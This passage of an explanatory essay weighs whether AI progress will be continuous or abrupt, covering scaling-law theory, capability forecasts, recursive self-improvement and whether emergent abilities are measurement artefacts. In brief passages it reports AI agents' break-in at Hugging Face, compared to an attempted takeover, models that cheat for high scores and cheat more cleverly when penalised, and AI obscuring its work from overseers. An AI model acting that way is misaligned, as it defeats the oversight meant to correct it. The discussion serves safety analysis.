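All of this is consistent with capability growing continuously. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The forecaster Tom Davidson, whose model the post discusses, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

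Christiano's forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2018 definition of slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast. It could count as slow only if the economic effects came years after the technology. His broader expectation that things would already be going badly wrong before the most powerful systems arrived has held up better.

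The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example. To someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's view, it looks like a useful failure, serious enough to get attention and small enough to survive. Christiano thinks it went almost as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He also doubts that developers know how to correct the failures they see. Their training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that is typical, a developer could observe a failure at each of many small steps and still end up with a model whose failures are harder to observe.

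### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Much of the confidence that progress is continuous comes from the smoothness of scaling laws for loss. But loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and it can fall smoothly even when none of those predictions improves smoothly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work out how this could happen. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills help with far more predictions than others, and training picks up the most useful ones first, so a larger model has all the skills of a smaller one plus some rarer ones. Finally, they suppose that the share of predictions that use skill number k falls off as a power law:

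p(k) ∝ k^−(a+1)

where a is a positive constant. In the simplest case each missing skill adds the same amount of loss whenever a prediction calls for it. A model that has the first n skills still pays this penalty on every prediction that needs skill n+1, n+2 and so on. Adding up the shares of all those predictions gives

remaining loss ∝ n^−a

where "remaining" means above the level that a model with every skill would reach.

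If a = 0.5, the loss remaining after 100 skills is proportional to 1/√100, or 0.1, and after 10,000 skills it is proportional to 0.01. The next skill then lowers the loss by a fraction of only a/n, which is 0.5/10,000, or 0.005%. The whole curve consists of jumps like this one, which are too small to see on a plot of average loss.

To relate loss to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills is then proportional to the size of the model, and the remaining loss falls as N^−a, the same form as the middle term of the Chinchilla formula. For data, they assume that learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples. Rarer skills therefore require more text, so loss falls more slowly with data than with model size, as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.5, going from 100 skills to 10,000 takes 100 times the parameters but 1,000 times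 the data.

They tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. Each input specifies a puzzle and contains a string of 100 ones and zeros. The network has to work out whether three particular digits in the string add up to an odd or an even number, and each puzzle uses a different set of three. Some puzzles come up much more often than others, following the power law with a = 0.4. Each puzzle had a rough threshold of network size, or amount of data, below which the networks didn't learn it and above which they did. The average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly, as predicted.

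Real language models match the theory less closely. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a public series of models of different sizes, and found some tokens on which the loss dropped sharply at one particular size. On most tokens the loss fell at several sizes, which they attribute to most predictions drawing on many skills. They concede that a simpler explanation might be that nothing discrete is happening, and that the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one model of each size. The measured exponent was about 0.083, much smaller than in the worked example. At that value, halving the remaining loss would take over 4,000 times as many skills.

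They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 predictions according to which of the smallest model's parameters mattered for each. If the theory is right, the group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite a few others.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' model accurately predicts the effect of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than strictly one by one. If so, the individual jumps would be more gradual than Michaud and colleagues assumed.

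### The one skill that might matter

A smooth loss curve is therefore only limited reassurance, because a single skill that is invisible on the plot may be dangerous. In the worked example, the ten-thousandth skill comes up in about one prediction in 2.6 million. Its place in the order depends on how often it helps to predict text, not on what somebody could do with it. It might be the last thing a model needs to break into a certain kind of computer system, or the understanding of its own situation that Krakovna and colleagues described. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about concealment, and the worked example adds the size of the "small step".

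Even so, if the theory is right, researchers could forecast when a skill will arrive by estimating how often it would help with predicting the training text, as Michaud and colleagues suggest. Tasks that matter also usually need many skills, which a model would pick up at different sizes, so partial success should come before full success. For example, models should be able to carry out parts of a cyberattack before they can run a whole one.

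Both replies work only if the developer knows what to look for. Partial success is also less reassuring when every step of a task has to succeed. A model that completes each step of a ten-step attack 80% of the time will complete the whole attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Testers who measured each step would see that change coming, but those who counted only completed attacks might not. The dispute over whether sudden gains come from the abilities themselves or from how people score them starts from cases like this.

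### The forecasting record

Forecasts of loss have been the most accurate. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from a curve fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computation, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the actual loss was very close to the forecast. Outsiders can't easily check whether developers still forecast this well. Cunningham and colleagues note that little information exists on the computation used to train models since 2024, and that developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

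The most useful long series for general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI puts the results of many tests on one scale. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

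The trend therefore changed once, in 2024, and has been steady since. The index didn't jump, but its slope nearly doubled. Progress stayed continuous, yet a forecast that extended the earlier line to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low. That error equals the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and is more than a year of progress at the new rate.

An average over many tests can stay on trend while one field improves faster, and this seems to have happened with computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models scored above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. Someone following only the general index would have had no reason to expect an unusual year for attacks by AI agents in 2026.

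METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, though a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to a fifth. This time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series sped up at about the same time as Epoch's, but nobody can tell from it whether progress after early 2026 continued at the same rate, slowed or sped up again. In the November interview, one of Patel's topics was why revenue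 growth was slowing if, as METR reported, AI progress had doubled. A doubling in the rate would be another change of slope like the one in 2024.

The most dramatic figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Nobody could have extrapolated these scores from the first result, but the test was new, so there was no established trend for them to break. Percentage scores also often climb steeply as models go from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them. The scores depend, too, on the software that connects a model to the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's standard software, which makes it comparable with the earlier scores.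 On the same day, the model scored 99.9%, about 37 points higher, with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

A more recent surprise came in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen, and that many people found this an "extremely alarming warning shot". Some of the suddenness came from OpenAI releasing 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model on a single day, but the advances were still sudden for everyone outside the company. Christiano's comparison with the previous decade is a judgement that nobody has checked by measurement.

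People who expected continuity made their most precise predictions about loss, and those have held up well. They have done reasonably well on average ability but worse on the rate of progress, because the slope changed and no accepted theory predicted when it would. Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years. He expects it to speed up, for a reason that doesn't depend on models getting bigger.

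### A break in calendar time with none in scale

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. If they do enough of it, progress could speed up abruptly in calendar time even if capability kept growing with scale as it had before.

To see how, we need to count better methods as well as bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying efficiency by the amount of computation gives effective computation. Their estimate from Epoch's data works out to a gain of about 15 index points for every tenfold increase in effective computation, and this rate has looked nearly constant over many factors of ten.

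Suppose this line stays straight, but AI systems that do research find improvements so quickly that a tenfold gain in effective computation takes a month instead of a year. A plot of ability against effective computation would look the same, even though people would see a year's worth of progress, at the old rate, every month.

Whether this can sustain itself depends on the strength of a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input, and multiply the links together. In their simplified version, progress speeds up on its own if

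return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement brings the next one faster, even with no extra people or chips. If it is less than 1, progress slows down unless somebody keeps adding people and chips. AI could therefore help researchers a great deal without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

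They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling every year. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, the same slope as before in different units. The remaining link has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

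There is hardly any direct evidence on this link, so the September 2026 estimate is rough. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's programming tool, studies had not firmly established that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers, surveyed in 2026, thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, well short of 15%.

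Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high because it rests on engineers' self-reports. A METR survey of technical workers gave a figure between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Engineering is also just one part of research, so speeding it up fourfold doesn't speed up research fourfold.

The loop may be stronger than that. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of building a model. With that figure, and everything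 else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Whether the loop is too weak to sustain itself therefore depends on which growth rate is more accurate.

Even a loop above the threshold might run only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they cut its use to a hundredth, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5 and can hardly fall further until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI helps most where results are easy to check. Research may also run short of good data or of computation for experiments. And a loop could speed up programming and mathematics without doing much for abilities that are harder to measure, so any abrupt change would be very uneven.

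Christiano thinks machine learning is similar enough to mathematics that the October surge could happen there too. He accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on computation, but the largest AI companies are putting a great deal of money and attention into automating it. His 2018 prediction that a weaker AI would improve itself slowly before a stronger one did so quickly holds up fairly well, since the present loop looks like the slow version. Some people who expect AI to spread through society as gradually as earlier technologies also make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the gradual view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

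Forecasters have not treated a strong acceleration as the most likely outcome. In a METR study from August 2025, before the events of 2026, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computation would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even this would not guarantee an acceleration.

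The case for correcting problems step by step depends on developers having enough time between models. If two models that used to come out a year apart came out a month apart, the difference between them would be no larger than before, but developers would have only a month to find what was wrong with the earlier one, fix it and check that the fix worked. They could use AI systems to check faster. Christiano expects that they will have to, because large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, and he points out that AI systems can obscure what they are doing.

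## The case that a theory of learning can be built

Correcting each model before the next one arrives would matter less if researchers could calculate what the next one will be like. That would require a theory of learning, which Pachocki doubts anyone will develop soon without more powerful AI. Statisticians had a theory of generalisation before neural networks became successful, but large networks did not meet its conditions.

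### Why the older theory fell short

Classical learning theory studies the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. The main theorems put an upper limit on this gap that depends on the capacity of the model class, roughly how many different patterns of answers its members could fit. Curves with many bends, for example, have more capacity than straight lines. If a class can fit almost anything, it's no surprise that one of its members fits the training data, so the fit is poor evidence about new data.

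In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this could explain the success of neural networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It correctly classified every training image and 86% of new images. Then they gave the training images random labels, so that a truck might be labelled a frog, and trained the same kind of network with the same settings. It again fitted every training label, but it correctly classified only 9.8% of new images, no better than guessing. A larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels spread over a thousand classes.

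A limit based on capacity depends only on the kind of network and the number of examples, which were the same in both runs. The gap was 14 points with the true labels and 90 points with the random ones. Any such limit must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 points, so it cannot explain the run with true labels. The good result did not depend on the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation either, since Zhang and colleagues had switched them off. Switching them on raised the score only to 89%.

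The old theorems are still correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a simple model class is necessary for a guarantee of generalisation that holds whatever the source of the data. A network without that guarantee can still generalise well on the data it actually receives.

### Double descent and simple solutions

As a model gets bigger, its error on new data often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they explained by saying that a model that is too big fits the noise in its training data.

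Lavie and colleagues consider fitting a curve to n noisy points using p adjustable coefficients. When p is smaller than n, there is one best curve. As p approaches n, this curve bends more to fit the noise, and its error on new points peaks when p equals n. When p is larger than n, infinitely many curves pass through every point, and gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the one with the smallest coefficients. In this example, that curve gets its overall shape from simple terms and uses complicated terms only slightly, to reach the noisy points, so the error falls again.

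Someone who tested only models just below the peak would conclude that bigger models are worse. Double descent is therefore a small, well-understood example of a trend that reverses beyond the tested range. It is less relevant to today's language models, which usually have more training tokens than parameters, as Chinchilla did.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neither double descent nor the random-label result requires a new theory. He thinks a model can be as flexible as we like, provided that it favours simple solutions among those that fit. His example is a polynomial with many terms, trained to minimise

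misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j²

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient on x^10 costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. Given points on a straight line, the model fits a straight line. Given pure noise, it uses the expensive terms and fits the noise. So it can memorise noise and still generalise from data with a simple structure, like the networks in Zhang's experiment.

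Wilson supports this with a theorem that is decades old. Before anyone sees the data, assign every possible model a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/2n)

where P is the weight of the trained model and n is the number of examples. Suppose the weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe the model, so that a model that compresses to K bits has ln(1/P) of about K ln 2. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence:

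- a model that compresses to 2,000 bits has a gap of at most about 12 points
- a model that has memorised random labels in ten classes needs at least 166,000 bits to store them, and its limit comes to about 107 points, which rules nothing out

Unlike capacity, this measure separates the two cases, and it can also give useful limits on the error of real networks. Wilson cites a calculation for the same photographs showing, with 95% confidence, that the error of a network with millions of parameters was at most 16.6%. He also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks, so the limits can get tighter with scale. Why this happens is still an open question.

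Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations based on the simplicity of individual models. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model to generalisation. A single model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since a model with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Wilson's formula does not fill this gap, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated models. Simplicity helps only if training on real data tends to produce models that the chosen weights favour, and the formula does not explain why it would.

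The formula is also of little use for forecasting. Someone has to train the model before they can measure its compressed size, and the result applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. The formula can help explain why an existing model generalises, but it can't predict what a model ten times larger will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) say they believe a more predictive theory is on its way. They propose to give up worst-case guarantees in order to predict the average case accurately, and to predict aggregate quantities such as loss rather than the value of every parameter, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They call this "learning mechanics" because training moves a network through the space of possible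 parameter values as forces move an object through physical space.

They have an advantage that most sciences lack. Researchers know the exact rule by which training changes each parameter, and they can record every value along the way. Simon and colleagues therefore think the main obstacle is complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden. They give five lines of evidence that researchers can overcome it:

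- Solvable cases: theorists can calculate how some simplified networks learn, and for some of them can accurately predict the error on new data.
- Limits: networks often become easier to describe if we imagine them as infinitely large.
- Empirical laws: some aggregate quantities follow simple formulas, as loss does in a scaling law.
- Hyperparameters: theorists can work out how some of the settings that engineers choose, such as the size of each training step, affect the outcome.
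- Universal behaviour: networks of different designs often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One empirical law concerns how sharply the loss curves around the network's current position. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x, so x shrinks if s is below 2/η, but each step overshoots by more than the last if s is above it. In networks trained on their whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain fairly precisely why the curvature stops rising there, but not why it rises at all in realistic networks.

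The five lines of evidence for a theory vary in strength. Scaling laws are measured regularities that still need an explanation, although Simon and colleagues note that the same was true of Kepler's laws until physicists explained them. They also acknowledge that no one has found simple laws for most aggregate quantities. As for universal behaviour, how similar two networks appear depends on how they are compared.

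Even a theory that predicted loss perfectly would leave open which abilities come with it.

### Networks of infinite width

Infinite width is the most developed of the limits. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a function of the sum. Theorists can describe the neurons in a very wide layer as a population without tracking each one.

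The network's behaviour in the limit depends on how it scales its output. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons' contributions multiplied by a constant, and training needs to change the output by about 1. If the constant is 1/√n, each contribution has to change by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. If the constant is 1/n, each contribution has to change by about 1, however many neurons there are.

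With the 1/√n scaling, the change in each neuron therefore shrinks towards zero as the network widens. The network's features, the internal patterns by which it represents an input, stay as they were at the random start, and training only changes how it combines them. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, which the 1/n scaling produces, the features change during training and neurons specialise in different aspects of the data.

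The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron one. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small constant, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions the smaller network used. With a constant 300 times bigger, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

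The lazy regime is much easier to solve than the rich regime, because training reduces to a form of linear regression with fixed features. But the rich regime is more realistic. Real networks learn features, so calculations based on the lazy regime often overestimate how much data these networks need.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Weather forecasters similarly divide the atmosphere into a grid, and a finer grid usually brings the answer closer to that of the exact equations. On this view, a wider network performs better because it approximates the infinite network more closely. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. Showing that being finite gives networks some general benefit they couldn't get any other way would refute it.

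If the hypothesis is right, widening an already wide network should change it less and less, with everything else fixed. That would make width alone an unlikely cause of an abrupt change. But developers increase the training data too, and a limit with infinitely many parameters and a fixed amount of data doesn't reproduce scaling laws. Theorists have to let parameters and data grow together, and some simplified models then have sharp thresholds, so the existence of an infinite limit doesn't guarantee smooth progress.

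### Setting the learning rate for a larger network

The theory of wide networks has already helped engineers choose the learning rate for very large models. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, training wastes computation, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Engineers usually find a good value by trying several, but this is impractical with a very large model.

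Under standard settings, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. As a rough calculation, suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of n inputs of about size 1, and one training step moves each weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss. These changes add up, so the sum changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, the sum changes by about 1 when the width is 1,000 and by about 10 when it is 10,000. A step that suited the narrow network is therefore ten times too large for the wide one. Dividing the learning rate by the width would correct this.

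The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules of this kind. It writes each learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

where η₀ does not depend on width, and theory supplies the exponent c. It also has rules for the size of the initial weights and the output. Together they ensure that features keep changing by a useful amount at any width. If training is neither to blow up nor to achieve nothing as width goes to infinity, only two kinds of behaviour are possible: the features freeze, as in the lazy regime, or they evolve, as under μP. Since most tasks require a network to learn features, theorists recommend μP.

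Simon and colleagues show results from Yang and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at several widths on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP. An engineer can therefore search for the best value of η₀ on a small model and use it for a large one.

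This is the best example so far of a theory that works across scale. It started from a calculation about networks of infinite size and produced a number that engineers can use for a model nobody has trained. It was easy to test, because wrong exponents would have made the best learning rate drift with width. But the number is only a setting that helps developers train the larger model well. It gives no information about what that model will be able to do or whether it will follow instructions.

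The theory behind μP is also incomplete. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but engineers transfer settings between finite networks, usually with widths far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer works only if the best setting stops changing at a modest width, and the theory of the limit doesn't show how soon that happens. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network stop changing early as width grows, and that these largely determine the best settings. Researchers have extended the method from width to depth, the number of layers, but other aspects of scale are still an open problem.

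### What theorists cannot yet calculate

The exponents in scaling laws are a harder test. Researchers still get them by fitting curves to trained models, and Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can reliably predict them across realistic settings.

There are several proposed explanations for the exponents. One is based on d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many if d = 2 and 1,024 times if d = 10. A network that fills in the gaps between examples would therefore improve more slowly when d is large. In Michaud's explanation, the exponent comes from how quickly skills become rarer. The exponents may also depend on the network's design and training method, so a theory of data alone might not be enough.

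Theorists want to derive scaling-law exponents because a fitted curve alone gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. A derivation would rest on assumptions that a developer could check for the next model. Without a derivation, developers can only find out where a scaling law stops working by training models until it fails.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) claim a partial answer in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*. They treat a language model as a stack of similar blocks and ask whether its performance approaches a limit as data, parameters and training steps all go to infinity. According to their proof, it does so only if the later blocks become more and more alike and never push two inputs further apart. They conclude that models like GPT-2 meet these conditions but models like GPT-1 do not. They also derive power laws for data and model size, with exponents that depend on properties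 of the blocks, the loss function and the class of models.

This is weaker than predicting a measured exponent, because their results are upper bounds on the error and the true error could fall faster. They also define emergent intelligence by the existence of the limit, which is not what Wei and colleagues meant by an emergent ability. Even if the proof is correct, a developer could not use it to predict the size at which a particular ability will appear.

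Simon and colleagues also concede that nobody has a unified, solvable model of deep nonlinear learning. Of the two main solvable models, deep linear networks have complicated training dynamics but can learn only linear relationships, while lazy networks can learn complicated relationships but have simple training dynamics. Theorists have solved some special cases that combine both kinds of complexity, but each covers only part of what real networks do.

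*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of problems with very many variables, describes related gaps. Much of the theory assumes that the data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and extending the theory to other data is an open problem. Problems also become harder when an algorithm has to learn from the data which structure matters, as a network does when it learns features.

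Some problems have enough data to find a hidden pattern in principle, but no known algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. Statisticians also don't yet know how this limit appears in systems trained like neural networks.

Their methods for locating such thresholds can also be badly wrong. One problem is to recover a hidden pattern from a noisy four-dimensional table with p entries along each side. One widely used framework implies that efficient algorithms need at least about p³ samples for symmetric tables, but known algorithms succeed with about p². For p = 100, the framework implies a minimum of about a million samples, while the algorithms need about 10,000. A theory of learning that made a similar mistake would predict that an ability was still far off when models were about to acquire it.

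### Answers to the sceptics

Some sceptics argue that if a theory of deep learning existed, decades of research would have found it. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone who needs one soon. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve their list of open problems within the next decade, whereas Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

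Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple to be informative about large language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a complete account of language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful. The success of μP supports this claim. Scaling laws, their other main example, support it less, because researchers found them by experiment.

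Sceptics also point out that people care about a model's behaviour, which is far removed from equations about weights. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, research on a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They hope that research on internal mechanisms will connect the other two fields, but describe it as still largely qualitative. This is the most serious of the objections for alignment, because nobody yet knows how to get from a law about loss or curvature to a prediction about whether a system will accept shutdown.

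The last objection is that AI will understand itself before we do, so humans don't need to work on the theory. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI working alone is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

The prediction that AI won't build a theory of learning alone looks less secure after the surge of AI mathematics in October 2026. The reasons given for optimism about such a theory also count against the prediction. If experiments on networks are quick and cheap, and researchers can measure everything, then an automated researcher could test its ideas quickly too. But much of the work is deciding which quantities and simplifications matter, and those decisions are harder to check than a proof.

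Their argument about oversight is stronger, but it supports having a theory that humans can understand, whoever discovers it. Pachocki may be right that finding one will take more powerful AI. People would then have to decide whether to trust a theory that came from the kind of system it describes. They could at least test it as researchers tested μP, by using it to make predictions about networks that nobody had trained and then training those networks themselves.

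## Whether sudden gains in ability are real or made by the measure

A theory that could locate abrupt changes would be useful only if abrupt changes happen. The best-known evidence for them is plots of test scores against model size, in which the score stays at the level of guessing for several sizes and then rises steeply. The steep rise may reflect a change in the models or only the way people scored them.

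### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected plots of this kind from earlier work and concluded that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models, which lack it. Its main examples used few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few solved problems and the model tackles a new one without further training. The examples came from the model families GPT-3 (OpenAI), LaMDA and PaLM (Google), and Gopher and Chinchilla (DeepMind).

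On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training, where the score jumped. LaMDA's score jumped at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. On the MMLU exams, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

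Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows that a flat curve can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. PaLM later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters with the same basic design, so more scale was enough.

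These plots have few points. PaLM's gain on Word in Context came somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the ability could have grown gradually over that nearly tenfold range. The scale at which an ability jumps also isn't fixed, as LaMDA's later start in arithmetic shows, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) also acknowledges that a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide steady improvement. On six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answer fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the paper calls this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a category.

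### The objection from measurement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this caveat into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss is (N/c)^−k, where N is the number of parameters and c and k are positive constants, then the chance of getting a token right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^−k)

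which also rises smoothly. An exact-match test gives a mark only when every token of the answer is right. If the answer has T tokens and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p^T. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

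The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the chance of getting each token right rises by 7 points, from 0.9 to 0.97, the exact-match score rises by 39 points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models, but the calculated curves look much like the published ones.

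A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If a model gets half its tokens right and each answer needs ten correct tokens, its true score is about one in a thousand. On a test of 200 such questions, it has an 82% chance of answering none correctly, so the plot would usually show zero.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, scores on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of digits that must be changed to correct the answer, performance improved steadily instead. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance.

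Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two measures: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because it depends on how many of the tests use those two measures. A better test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored its outputs with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

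Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by average error. When they instead counted the photographs that a network reconstructed to within a fixed error, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a measure can create a jump, but not that a measure created any particular jump in a language model.

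Chance may account for some of the other apparent jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which researchers could combine with about 40 measures and ten model families. Some of these nearly 90,000 combinations would show a jump by chance.

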